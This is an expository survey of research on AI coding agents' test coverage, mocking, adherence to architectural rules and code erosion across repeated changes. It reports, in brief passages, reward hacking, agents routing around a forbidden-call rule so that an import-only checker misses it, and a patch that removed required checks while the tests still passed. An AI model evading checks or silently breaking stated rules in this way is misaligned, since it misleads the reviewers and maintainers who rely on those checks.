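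The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The cutoff for the worst tenth of gaps rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps but did not eliminate them. Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than writing them one at a time, so an agent that honestly tries to do both may succeed only at writing the individual features.

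Adding visible tests of combined features helped in some cases. It cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and changed it little on several others. An agent can learn from better tests that the parts of its program need to work together, but it still has to find a design that lets them.

### When the agent writes the tests

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. In the table experiment, the agents without access to the 222 tests wrote between 1 and 11 test files of their own. These checked pieces of code in isolation and missed much of what happens when someone clicks and drags in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". The library it wrote failed 33 of the 222 tests.

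A test also reflects its author's misunderstanding. The shop's first write-off button and its test both ignored the stock log, because the programmer who wrote them didn't know that the log mattered. An agent that didn't know this would make the same mistake in both the code and the test. The passing test shows that the code does what the agent intended, but gives no independent evidence that the intention was right. More tests by the same agent are likely to share the mistake, much as versions of a program written by separate programmers can fail together.

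*Mocks* can hide a further kind of mistake. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service, that gives prepared answers during a test. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and a test that charged a real credit card would be a bad idea. But the test then depends on what its author believes about the component. Suppose an agent writes a new button that correctly calls the shop's stock function, and tests it with a mock in place of that function:

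```
def test_write_off():
    change_stock = Mock()
    write_off("lamp", change_stock)
    change_stock.assert_called_with("lamp", 1, "damaged")
```

The test checks that the button sends a change of 1, and it passes. But the real function adds the quantity it receives, so a write-off should send −1. With ten lamps in stock, pressing the real button would leave 11. A test that called the real function and checked the count would have caught the error. Even an accurate mock can become wrong later if somebody changes the real component without updating the mock.

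In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), Hora and Robbes looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of edits) from 2025, in 2,168 projects that had configuration files for coding agents. Agents wrote or co-wrote 48,563 of the commits, and 23% of these added or changed tests, compared with 13% of the rest. Among the commits that added or changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

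Part of this difference comes from which projects use agents most. Hora and Robbes compared commits within the same project. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical figures were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible effect. In projects with at least 50, they were 36% and 28%, a small effect. Some of the "other" commits may contain AI-written code that left no trace in the project's history, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

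The study counted mocks by searching for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and did not judge whether each one was appropriate. Home Assistant, a home-automation project where agents are instructed to mock outside services, had one of the highest counts of agent commits with mocks. In Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, coding agents are instructed to mock only the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, but two of them seemed unrelated to a language model.

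## How well coding agents keep to architectural rules

A coding agent can learn a project's architectural rules, such as which parts of a program may call which others, by reading them in its prompt or a file, or by inferring them from the code. In the shop example, a programmer could write "only the stock function may change the counts". Without that sentence, an agent would have to notice that every sale, return and delivery goes through the function, and conclude that a write-off should too. An agent that breaks an unstated rule may never have known about it, whereas one that breaks a stated rule has ignored it, failed to see that it applied or been unable to follow it.

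### Three rules in a prompt

In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service many times under a growing number of structural rules. The service was the backend for a small blogging site, with 19 API endpoints. A fixed set of tests sent 32 requests and checked 291 assertions about the replies, for instance that an article is marked as a favourite after a request to favourite it.

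Every prompt named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries that handle the routine parts of a web service. It then added up to three rules:

- The code must have four layers (request handling, business logic, data access and data structures), each in its own directory, and each layer may depend only on the one below it.
- The service must keep its data in a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL.
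- The code must use a particular object-relational mapper, a library that lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects.

The third rule makes sense only together with the second, so each framework has ten valid combinations, which makes 80 tasks in all. Separate checkers searched the finished code for signs that the agent had followed the rules. A run that broke any of its rules scored zero, even if it passed the tests.

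Among the more capable combinations of model and agent program, the share of assertions passed was on average 30 percentage points lower with all three structural rules than with none. The table shows six of these combinations. The results in the first three rows come from a subset of 16 tasks.

| Model and agent program | No rules | Three rules, tests only | Three rules, tests and checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
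| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85% | 54% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73% | 30% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 66% | 55% | 52% |

The last two columns differ only in the penalty for breaking a rule. Removing the penalty reduces the average loss from 30 points to 28, so only about two points came from ignored structure. The rest came from broken behaviour, which the tests detected. Of the runs that had structural rules and passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke a rule, and only these violations were silent. In a review of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, about 71% of the failures were errors in the program's logic and 1% were broken rules.

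But these agents seldom completed the task, so there were few runs in which a violation could have gone unnoticed. With all three rules in place, even the best combination passed every assertion in only 8.3% of its runs.

The checkers were also more lenient than the rules. The prompt said that only the business logic may use the data-access layer, but the checker looked only for imports that point upwards, such as data-access code that imports a request handler. A request handler that skips the business logic and imports the data-access code directly breaks the rule but passes the check, because that import points downwards. An agent could also pass by importing the required mapper and never using it. Dente and colleagues correctly reply that missed violations cannot inflate the 30-point loss, but the misses would make the silent part of that loss look smaller than it was.

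Most of the loss also had little to do with architecture. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single rule. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points and requiring SQLite by 14, while requiring the layers lowered them by 9 and the mappers by less than 2. An agent with no database rule can keep its data in memory, so a database rule adds a component that can go wrong. Faulty queries and database errors made up almost half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors. An extra rule may occasionally help by leaving fewer choices open. GPT-5.2 passed 27% of assertions with two rules and 48% once the prompt also named the mapper, though it attempted only four tasks at each level.

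### Whether a written architecture helps

Canedo (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, that giving an agent an architecture makes its work much better. Agents built a service in which users create tasks, comment on them and receive notifications. The architecture divided it into five smaller services that each kept their own data and could not call one another. Each had to announce events, such as a new comment, on a shared *event bus*, and the others reacted to the events they subscribed to.

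Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the system three times from a list of required features, and three times from the same list plus a prose description of the architecture. A second copy of the model then rated the code from 1 to 10.

| Average of three runs | Features only | Features and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: overall | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Judge: keeps to the architecture | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Judge: obeys the rules | 3.0 | 8.0 |
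| Judge: code quality | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Automated architecture check | 96.8% | 100% |
| Required addresses present | 100% | 100% |

Without the description, the agent built working systems that had every required address but no event bus. The comparison is partly circular, because the judge marked these systems down for breaking rules that nobody had given the agent. It is good evidence that the agent follows an architecture it has been given, but the evidence that the architecture improves the software is much weaker, resting on a rise of 1.7 points in code quality over six runs. The automated check barely distinguished the two groups, and gave 96.8% to systems that lacked the central part of the design.

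Dente and colleagues kept the service's interface fixed, added rules and tested whether the result still worked, while Canedo mostly measured whether the code matched the description and ran no behavioural tests comparable to the 291 assertions. The task-management service also kept all its data in memory, which avoided the kind of rule that had hurt agents' performance the most. Both results can be true, because agents can largely follow a short written architecture even when doing so makes it harder for them to write a program that works.

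Canedo's main experiment kept the architecture the same and varied how the prompt described it. Six models each built the system three times from each of five description formats, for 90 runs in all. The format hardly affected Sonnet's scores, but it mattered for several weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules in all three of its runs from prose, with ten violations in total. It had no violations in the three runs where the prompt gave explicit import rules and TypeScript interfaces, which list each service's functions and data types as code. Each model had only three runs per format, so these differences are suggestive at best.

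The same runs include violations that an automatic check missed. When someone comments on a task, the person assigned to it should get a notification. The comment service has no record of who that is and isn't allowed to call the task service to find out. In the best runs, the code that receives requests looked up the person and passed the name along with the comment. Other agents found ways around the rule. One way is to give the comment service a reference to another service when the program starts. The comment service can then call that service without importing it, so a checker that reads only imports misses the violation.

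How often agents appear to break stated rules depends heavily on how violations are measured. In 11 of the 90 runs, the checker reported no violations but the judge gave 5 or less for obeying the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro with TypeScript interfaces got 100% from the automated check but the lowest average score from the judge. The judge was not reliable either, and once gave full marks to code in which the checker had found a forbidden import.

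### Longer rulebooks

An agent can keep track of three rules throughout a task, but real projects have far more. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. They gave agents 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a complete pull request each time. They also linked to the guides and told the agents to read them first, but the agents looked for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Putting all the rules in one local file raised compliance by an average of 8.75 percentage points, but the agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules.

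The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, so the problem also affects recent models. But few of these rules are architectural. About two-thirds concern documentation, coding style or how to write tests. The algebra library SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, but no part of the program depends on that limit.

The constraints in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to design assumptions. Most projects never write such assumptions down in one place, and reviewers mention them only when a patch breaks one. Yu and colleagues used a language model to collect them from past code reviews, checked the results by hand, and matched 1,787 constraints to 495 issues in six projects. Another model then judged whether agents' patches satisfied the constraints.

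One of the issues came from Django, the web framework, and concerned duplicate results from a database. The developers first added a call to `distinct()` to remove the duplicates. The fix passed the tests and the developers merged it, but they later withdrew it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. Django has to support several databases, so the fix had broken a design assumption. Nearly ten years passed before they settled on a different solution. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro, given the same issue, also added `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

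Fewer than half of the agents' patches that passed the tests satisfied all the design constraints on their issue. Patches that passed were hardly more likely to respect the design than patches that failed. The strongest association between passing the tests and respecting the design was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

Yu and colleagues also tried telling the agents the constraints for each issue. This lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and the rate stayed above 30%. In *Constraint Decay*, where the agents were also told the rules, the rate was 0.7%. Some of the gap may come from the judging, since a language model can flag violations that a search for import statements cannot. The rules also differ in kind. "Use PostgreSQL" applies to the whole program, and an agent can easily tell whether it has complied. A constraint from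 a code review typically says which of several solutions suits which situation, so the agent must first recognise the situation. Naur thought that no list of rules could supply this ability, and these results are consistent with his view but do not prove it.

### Rules that the code already breaks

A stated rule may also describe the code incorrectly. Agents start each session with no memory of the project, so developers write *context files*, such as `AGENTS.md`, that describe the code and its rules. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked the code against 184 rules from such files about which parts of a project may import which others. Thirty-three of the rules (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of these stayed broken.

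Many such rules describe an architecture the team is still working toward. For example, a team replacing an old library may tell agents not to import it while dozens of files still do. An agent that imitates those files instead of following its instructions will import the library too, and its patch will look to a reviewer like the surrounding code.

Ghimire and Damian also checked whether 7,480 later commits broke the rules. Of the commits with visible signs of an agent's help, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits. With only 14 breaks in total, the difference could easily be chance. Both rates are far lower than the 43.1% that Dang and colleagues found, but they measure something different. They give the chance that a single commit newly breaks one of a project's few import rules, and most commits have no reason to add a forbidden import.

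### Rules that nobody states

Some of the agents in *Constraint Decay* failed because of rules missing from the prompt. Fastify, one of the eight frameworks, by default rejects a certain kind of request if its body is empty. This default caused half of the logic errors in a sample of failed runs by MiniMax-M2.5. The interface and tests were the same for every framework, but agents passed on average about 50% of assertions with Express, Koa and Flask, which require programmers to spell out most of what happens. They averaged about 25% with Django and FastAPI, where much depends on conventions, such as where a file is or how the code declares a type.

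Dente and colleagues also removed features from five finished versions of the blogging service and asked agents to put them back. The existing code had layers, a database and a mapper, but the prompt mentioned none of these. GPT-5.2 restored the service completely in 50% to 55% of runs, depending on the agent program, and the three other models did so in 13% to 48%. These figures measure how often the service worked again, not whether the restored code fitted the layers around it, which is harder to measure when nobody has written the rules down.

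Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, approached that difficulty by looking for contradictions between two parts of a project, which a program can find without knowing what the designers intended. They sorted the contradictions into eight kinds. The table lists these kinds and the number of each that their detectors found, first in code that models wrote for the study and then in existing projects built with AI.

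| Kind of violation | Example | Study's own runs | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved name | Code imports a module that doesn't exist | 2 | 62 |
| Misused internal function | A call doesn't match the function's definition | 3 | 177 |
| Missing package | Code needs an outside library that the project never lists | 3 | 474 |
| Undeclared setting | Code reads a setting that no configuration file mentions | 12 | 148 |
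| Missing resource | Code opens a file that isn't there, or a function fails to return the value it promises | 29 | 270 |
| Incoherent control flow | A loop can never end | 0 | 16 |
| Mismatch between files | One file writes `user_name` and another reads `username` | 18 | 5 |
| Missing security guard | One operation lacks the login check that similar ones have | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 67 | 1,152 |

### Finding contradictions with a graph

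The detectors work on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In a graph of a project's settings, the points are pieces of code, setting names and configuration files. Lines join each piece of code to the settings it reads, and each configuration file to the settings it declares. A setting that code reads but no configuration file declares is a violation.

To build this graph for a Python project, Mothukuri and Parizi's program takes four steps:

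1. It lists every place where the code reads a setting in a way that causes an error if the setting is missing.
2. It drops the places where the code handles that error or supplies a default value.
3. It collects the names of all the settings declared in the project's configuration files.
4. It reports every name from the first list that doesn't appear in the second.

One project it examined was hypertropher-app, a web application built with AI tools. The code reads four settings that none of the project's configuration files declare, including the address of its database service and a key for Google Maps. A strict type checker accepts this because code can legally read a setting that doesn't exist.

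A setting that is missing from the configuration files doesn't always cause a failure, though Mothukuri and Parizi treat it as if it does. Programmers often keep secret keys out of a project's files on purpose and enter them on the server that runs the program. The application may well work for its author. But anyone else who installs it will need four settings that aren't in the configuration files, so the detector has at least found an unwritten assumption.

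Detecting the missing login check requires a different graph, which links each address in a web service to the checks that run before it. Suppose the shop has ten addresses for managing orders, and nine of them require the user to log in. An agent added the tenth, which deletes an order, without the login check. A test that logs in and deletes an order still passes, because the address works whether or not the user is logged in. The detector groups the ten addresses by the start of their names and finds the check that most of them share. If at least 90% have that check, the detector reports any address that lacks it and can change or delete data.

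This detector found no cases in either part of the study. Mothukuri and Parizi suggest that most of the existing projects apply one login check to the whole application, so no single address can differ from the others. The 90% threshold is probably another reason. The detector examines any group of at least four addresses, but if one of four lacks the check, only 75% have it and the detector reports nothing. It can report a single omission only in a group of ten or more, and small applications rarely have that many addresses for one purpose. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents omit login checks.

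### What the detectors found

For the study's own runs, Mothukuri and Parizi had two models attempt 60 tasks from ten established open-source projects, with varying amounts of the project's code in the prompt. The detectors found the 67 violations in the resulting 336 pieces of code. Type checkers caught two of them, and tests, security scanners and simple text searches caught none. Tasks that cut across the whole system had about 45 violations per 100 attempts, compared with 16 for tasks in a single file and 13 for those in several files.

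Showing the models more code didn't reliably help. There were 8 violations in 96 attempts when the prompt contained only the task, and 18 in 72 when it also contained the files that the real developers had needed. The models used no undeclared settings in the second case, perhaps because they could then see the settings' proper names.

The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. They wrote code in response to a prompt, whereas a current agent would also run it and could detect many of these failures. The 67 cases are therefore poor evidence of how often agents now make such mistakes, but more useful as evidence about the standard checks, which would miss the same contradictions in code written by anyone.

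Mothukuri and Parizi also used their own detectors to define what counted as a violation. They had no independent list of the code's faults, so nobody knows how many contradictions the detectors missed. They checked 20 of the 67 findings by hand and confirmed all of them. The other 47 belong to the two largest categories, missing resources and mismatches between files. For these, they refined the detectors until they saw no more false alarms, and they say that an independent audit has yet to be done. Some findings also don't concern a system's design. For example, a function that sometimes fails to return a value is an ordinary bug that a programmer can see without looking at any other file.

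The detectors reported 1,152 violations in 35 of the 43 existing projects. The largest group, with 474, is missing packages. A known weakness of this detector is that it relies on a Python package having the same name in the code as in the public list of packages. The names usually match, but a programmer who installs `PyYAML` writes `import yaml`, which the detector can wrongly report as a missing package. These errors can carry over to the detectors for unresolved names and misused functions, which start from the list of missing packages. The three categories make up 62% of the reported violations. The study has no comparison group of similar projects that people wrote without AI, so it can't show that AI made the problem worse.

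### A check in the wrong place

This kind of graph can show that two files use inconsistent names. It is much less likely to show that code is in the wrong place, because everything the misplaced code refers to may exist. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three patches in which agents put code in the wrong place. The benchmark mainly measures how agents' work declines over successive changes, but the paper also compares some of the agents' patches with those the projects' developers wrote.

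The first comes from Dubbo, a Java framework that lets programs call functions on other computers. When a call arrives, Dubbo uses a chain of components called resolvers to work out a value for each parameter. A resolver's `accept()` method reports whether it will handle a parameter, and its `resolveValue()` method then produces the value. The last resolver in the chain is a fallback for parameters that no other resolver has accepted.

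Some parameters are streams, which deliver data continuously. The fallback resolver wrongly tried to decode them like ordinary values, and the agent had to stop it. The agent and the developers both solved this by calling `isStream()` to check for streams. The developers put the check in `resolveValue()`, so the fallback still handles the parameter but skips the decoding, and Dubbo supplies the real stream afterwards.

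The agent put the same check in `accept()`. This also prevents the decoding, but it breaks an assumption the chain depends on, that the last resolver accepts whatever remains. The fallback is that last resolver, so if it rejects a parameter, no other resolver is left to take it, and Dubbo never reaches the step where it would supply the stream. Read on its own, the agent's version looks slightly neater, because there is no obvious reason for a resolver that can't decode streams to accept them.

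Three of Dubbo's existing tests failed because they relied on the fallback accepting such parameters, so this violation was not silent. Without those tests, a reviewer would have had to know why the fallback accepts parameters that it can't decode to catch the violation.

In the second case, the tests did pass. Nushell is a command-line program with its own programming language, and the agent had to make it report an error when someone writes `break` or `continue` outside a loop. The specification required a particular function in the compiler to return this error. The developers made that function check whether the statement was inside a loop, and added an exception for the one situation where the check was known to give a false alarm. The agent removed the checks, deleted the function that tells the compiler whether it is inside a loop, and suppressed the error in every block of code.

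The tests still passed because another function later in the compiler happened to catch the same mistake, so the user sees an error either way. But the required function no longer does what the specification says, and a programmer who later needs to know whether the compiler is inside a loop will have to rebuild a way to check. The agent had the rule in writing, so this is an example of the silent kind of failure that was so rare in *Constraint Decay*. Deng and colleagues chose their cases by hand and don't say how common such patches are.

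The third patch, also for Nushell, changed the error for a command whose output has the wrong type. The error used to store the expected type as structured data, which other code could examine. The agent's method of comparing types could produce several expected types at once, so the agent stored them as text. The patch passed all the tests for the new feature, and people can learn what they need from the message. But code that needs the expected type now has to extract it from the message's wording, and will break if somebody changes that wording.

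## How small violations build up over repeated changes

A patch that breaks a design assumption becomes part of the code that the next author reads. In Nushell, an agent stored an error's expected type as text. The next programmer can pass the tests more quickly by searching that text than by restoring the structured data. Once several functions search the text, anyone who restores the structured data has to change them all.

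### How an exception becomes a convention

The shop's write-off button broke the rule that only the stock function may change the counts, so it never triggered the automatic reorders added later. A programmer who traces the missing orders to the button could make it call the stock function or copy the reorder code into it. Either fix would work, and a programmer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to prefer the first. But the second puts the reorder threshold in two places, and anyone who changes it must find both.

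Then the staff ask for a button to set lamps aside as photography samples. The developer who builds it looks for something similar, finds the write-off button and copies it. This is reasonable, because the write-off button works, has tests and passed review, and nothing in its code shows that it is an exception.

Copying alone can spread a violation. Before the new button, sales, returns and deliveries used the stock function and write-offs did not, so one in four of the places that changed stock broke the rule. Suppose the author of each new feature picks one of the existing places at random and imitates it. On average the share stays at a quarter, so by the time the shop has 24 such places, about six break the rule. But the early choices strongly affect the outcome, because each copy makes further copies of the same kind more likely. In the long run, there is a one-in-eight chance that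 most of the places break the rule. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Real authors don't choose at random. They may prefer the newest example, which helps the violation spread, or a reviewer who knows the rule may stop it.

The original assumption also becomes harder to recover. A newcomer who finds six places that change the count directly will probably conclude that the stock function is one of several accepted methods. The reason for the rule may survive only in an old commit message or in the memory of someone who has left. Repair also takes much longer, because there are six copies to replace instead of one, and each has changed in small ways.

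### Erosion and drift

Naur's compiler, with its amorphous additions, decayed in roughly this way. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at IBM and later at Imperial College, had already proposed a general law about such decay, the second in a set of laws of software evolution that he was working on with Laszlo Belady by 1975. The law, as Rickard quotes it in *Laws of Software Evolution*, is that the complexity of a program in continual use and change "increases unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". An earlier version, quoted in Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002), uses "entropy" instead of complexity, by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics.

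Under Lehman's law, a program becomes more complex as it is changed unless someone works to prevent it. That exception makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that somebody must have worked on any program that got simpler. The law is more useful as a description of what happens by default, when each author adds a feature and nobody is responsible for simplifying the code.

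*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) describes an architecture as a set of elements, the form in which they fit together, and the rationale for both. It distinguishes two kinds of decline. *Architectural erosion* comes from violating the architecture and makes a system brittle. *Architectural drift* comes from insensitivity to the architecture. Developers add code that breaks no rule but ignores the design, and the system loses its coherence.

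The write-off button is an example of erosion. An example of drift would be three features that all call the stock function correctly but record the reason for a loss as "damaged", "broken" and "DMG" respectively. No rule forbids this, but anyone who wants the total cost of breakages has to find all three labels. Perry and Wolf thought drift led to erosion, because an architecture is easier to violate when people can no longer see it clearly.

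### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks cannot show either kind of decline, because the agent makes only one change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out the design from the code.

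The specifications describe only what a user or another program would observe and leave the internal structure to the agent, which never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. The first version finds exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to deal with that logic again at the second and fifth checkpoints.

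Of the 15 models in the paper, GPT-5.5 did best, getting 14.8% of checkpoints fully correct. No agent solved an entire problem. Each checkpoint includes all the tests from earlier ones, so an uncorrected mistake at one checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail. Without those earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

### A formula for structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the shape of the code. They start from *cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly one plus the number of points at which a function can branch. Each function gets a mass:

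mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Take a program with three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| C | 5 | 36 | 5 × 6 = 30 |

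Only A has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200 / 250 = 0.80. Splitting A into four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of about 6, would reduce erosion to 0.

This measure is narrower than Perry and Wolf's idea of erosion, and it doesn't detect broken assumptions directly. Suppose function B belongs to the shop, and a programmer adds the line that lowers the count without a log entry. The line has no branch, so B's complexity stays at 5 while its length goes from 16 lines to 17. B's mass rises to 20.6, and the program's erosion falls slightly, from 0.800 to 0.798, even though the new line breaks an assumption. A long function full of branches can also raise erosion while respecting every assumption in the system.

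A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of needlessly wordy code.

### How the agents' code changed

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. Programs that gain features will have more complex functions, but erosion is a share of the total, so it need not rise as a program grows.

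In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, one for each way of writing the option (such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`). A single helper function could have replaced all these branches, but the agent didn't write one at any checkpoint.

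Copying was also the main reason the agents' code grew more verbose as the work went on. Duplicated code increased by 96%, while the density of wordy patterns barely changed.

Whether erosion made the programs fail is much less clear. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with the cost of that checkpoint (0.167). Line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Later checkpoints cost 2.2 times as much as first ones on average, but larger programs cost more to read and change even when their structure is sound.

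### Comparison with human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
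| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The difference in level is large and does not depend on a project's popularity, since erosion averaged between 0.32 and 0.37 in every group of repositories. The difference in speed is harder to interpret. A step is a checkpoint for the agents but the gap between two sampled commits for the repositories, which might cover an afternoon's work or a year's. The agents' programs were also new, while many of the repositories were mature and had maintainers who could reject bad patches. Finally, the agents were told to implement the specification completely, and then told, "That is all you need to do."

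Erosion did not rise in nearly half of the human repositories for which Orlanski and colleagues could measure a trend. This fits Lehman's claim that complexity grows unless people work to control it, and such work can apparently hold complexity steady for years.

Some of the repositories' recent commits probably contain AI-written code. Of the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% were more eroded afterwards. The typical increase in erosion was only 0.014, about half of what an agent added in one checkpoint.

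### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and padding. A "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution and then tidy up.

According to the paper's abstract, such guidance reduced initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third. The detailed results support this figure for verbosity but show a larger drop in erosion. With the anti-slop prompt, average verbosity was 27% to 36% lower than with the basic prompt, and average erosion was 34% to 58% lower. For GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because the prompt warned against the things the formula counts.

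The prompts had little effect on the rate of decline. The code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. A better start still helps, because at that rate GPT-5.5 would take more than 20 checkpoints to lose its 28-point advantage, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. A real project, however, may have thousands of changes.

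The cleaner code was not more correct. GPT-5.5 fully passed 9.2% of checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, down from 14.8%. The two prompts also raised costs by an average of 12%.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, includes several models released after the paper's experiments. The table shows some of its results, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Model and reasoning effort | Checkpoints fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
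|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the leaderboard, but it leads GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints out of 196. Its code is much less wordy, and at the higher setting it is less verbose than the average human repository. But none of the newer models in the table has clearly lower erosion than GPT-5.5, and all are well above the human average of 0.34. Astra and Opus 5.5 both had lower erosion with more reasoning effort, though Opus passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

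GPT-5.4, an older model, has the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, at 0.28. Its figures match the paper's anti-slop run, although the leaderboard doesn't label them as such, so it is not a fair comparison with models that had the basic prompt.

### AI-written commits in real projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied projects that, unlike a benchmark, have maintainers to clean up after the agent. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories, each recorded as authored or co-authored by one of five AI assistants. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit and attributed a new problem to the commit only if it was on a changed line. They then checked whether the same problem was still in the latest version of the project.

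About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the 484,366 problems, 89% were *code smells*, such as unused variables or code that catches every possible error and ignores it. Smells make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version. Age made little difference, with 22.8% of problems more than nine months old remaining, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If maintainers were steadily working through the backlog, fewer of the older problems should remain. One explanation is that people fix most problems soon after the commit, or never. The comparison is rough because the older commits may also have come from different tools and projects.

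The total number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, mostly because the number of AI-written commits grew. The same commits removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added. This cleanup is some of the work that Lehman's law calls for. The assistants did worse on security, introducing about 1.5 times as many problems as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human commits, because they could not be sure which commits were written without AI. When they checked 99 of the reported problems by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm. They also say that their tools do not cover architectural decline, so the tools would not have flagged the write-off button.

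*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that didn't. According to Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, development in the 807 adopting repositories sped up a great deal for a short time, while complexity and code-checker warnings rose substantially and stayed up. The comparison group makes this study better evidence that the tools themselves contributed, though it also measures only the structure of the code.

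### Whole projects built with AI

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten applications, one feature at a time. A researcher planned the work with Cursor, tested each feature and reported faults, but wrote no code. The applications averaged about 17,000 lines and met 91% of their requirements on manual inspection.

Two code checkers then reported 1,305 and 3,193 design problems, the second figure after the researchers had removed 1,612 false alarms. The totals mean little by themselves, because many of the 3,193 are minor matters of style, such as writing `window` where the checker prefers `globalThis`, and there were no comparable human projects. The examples are more informative. In an app for learning Chinese vocabulary, six methods that produced quizzes at three levels of difficulty contained about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique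 ones. The quizzes work, but anyone who fixes a fault in the shared logic has to fix it three times, and a programmer who adds a fourth level has three examples of copying to follow.

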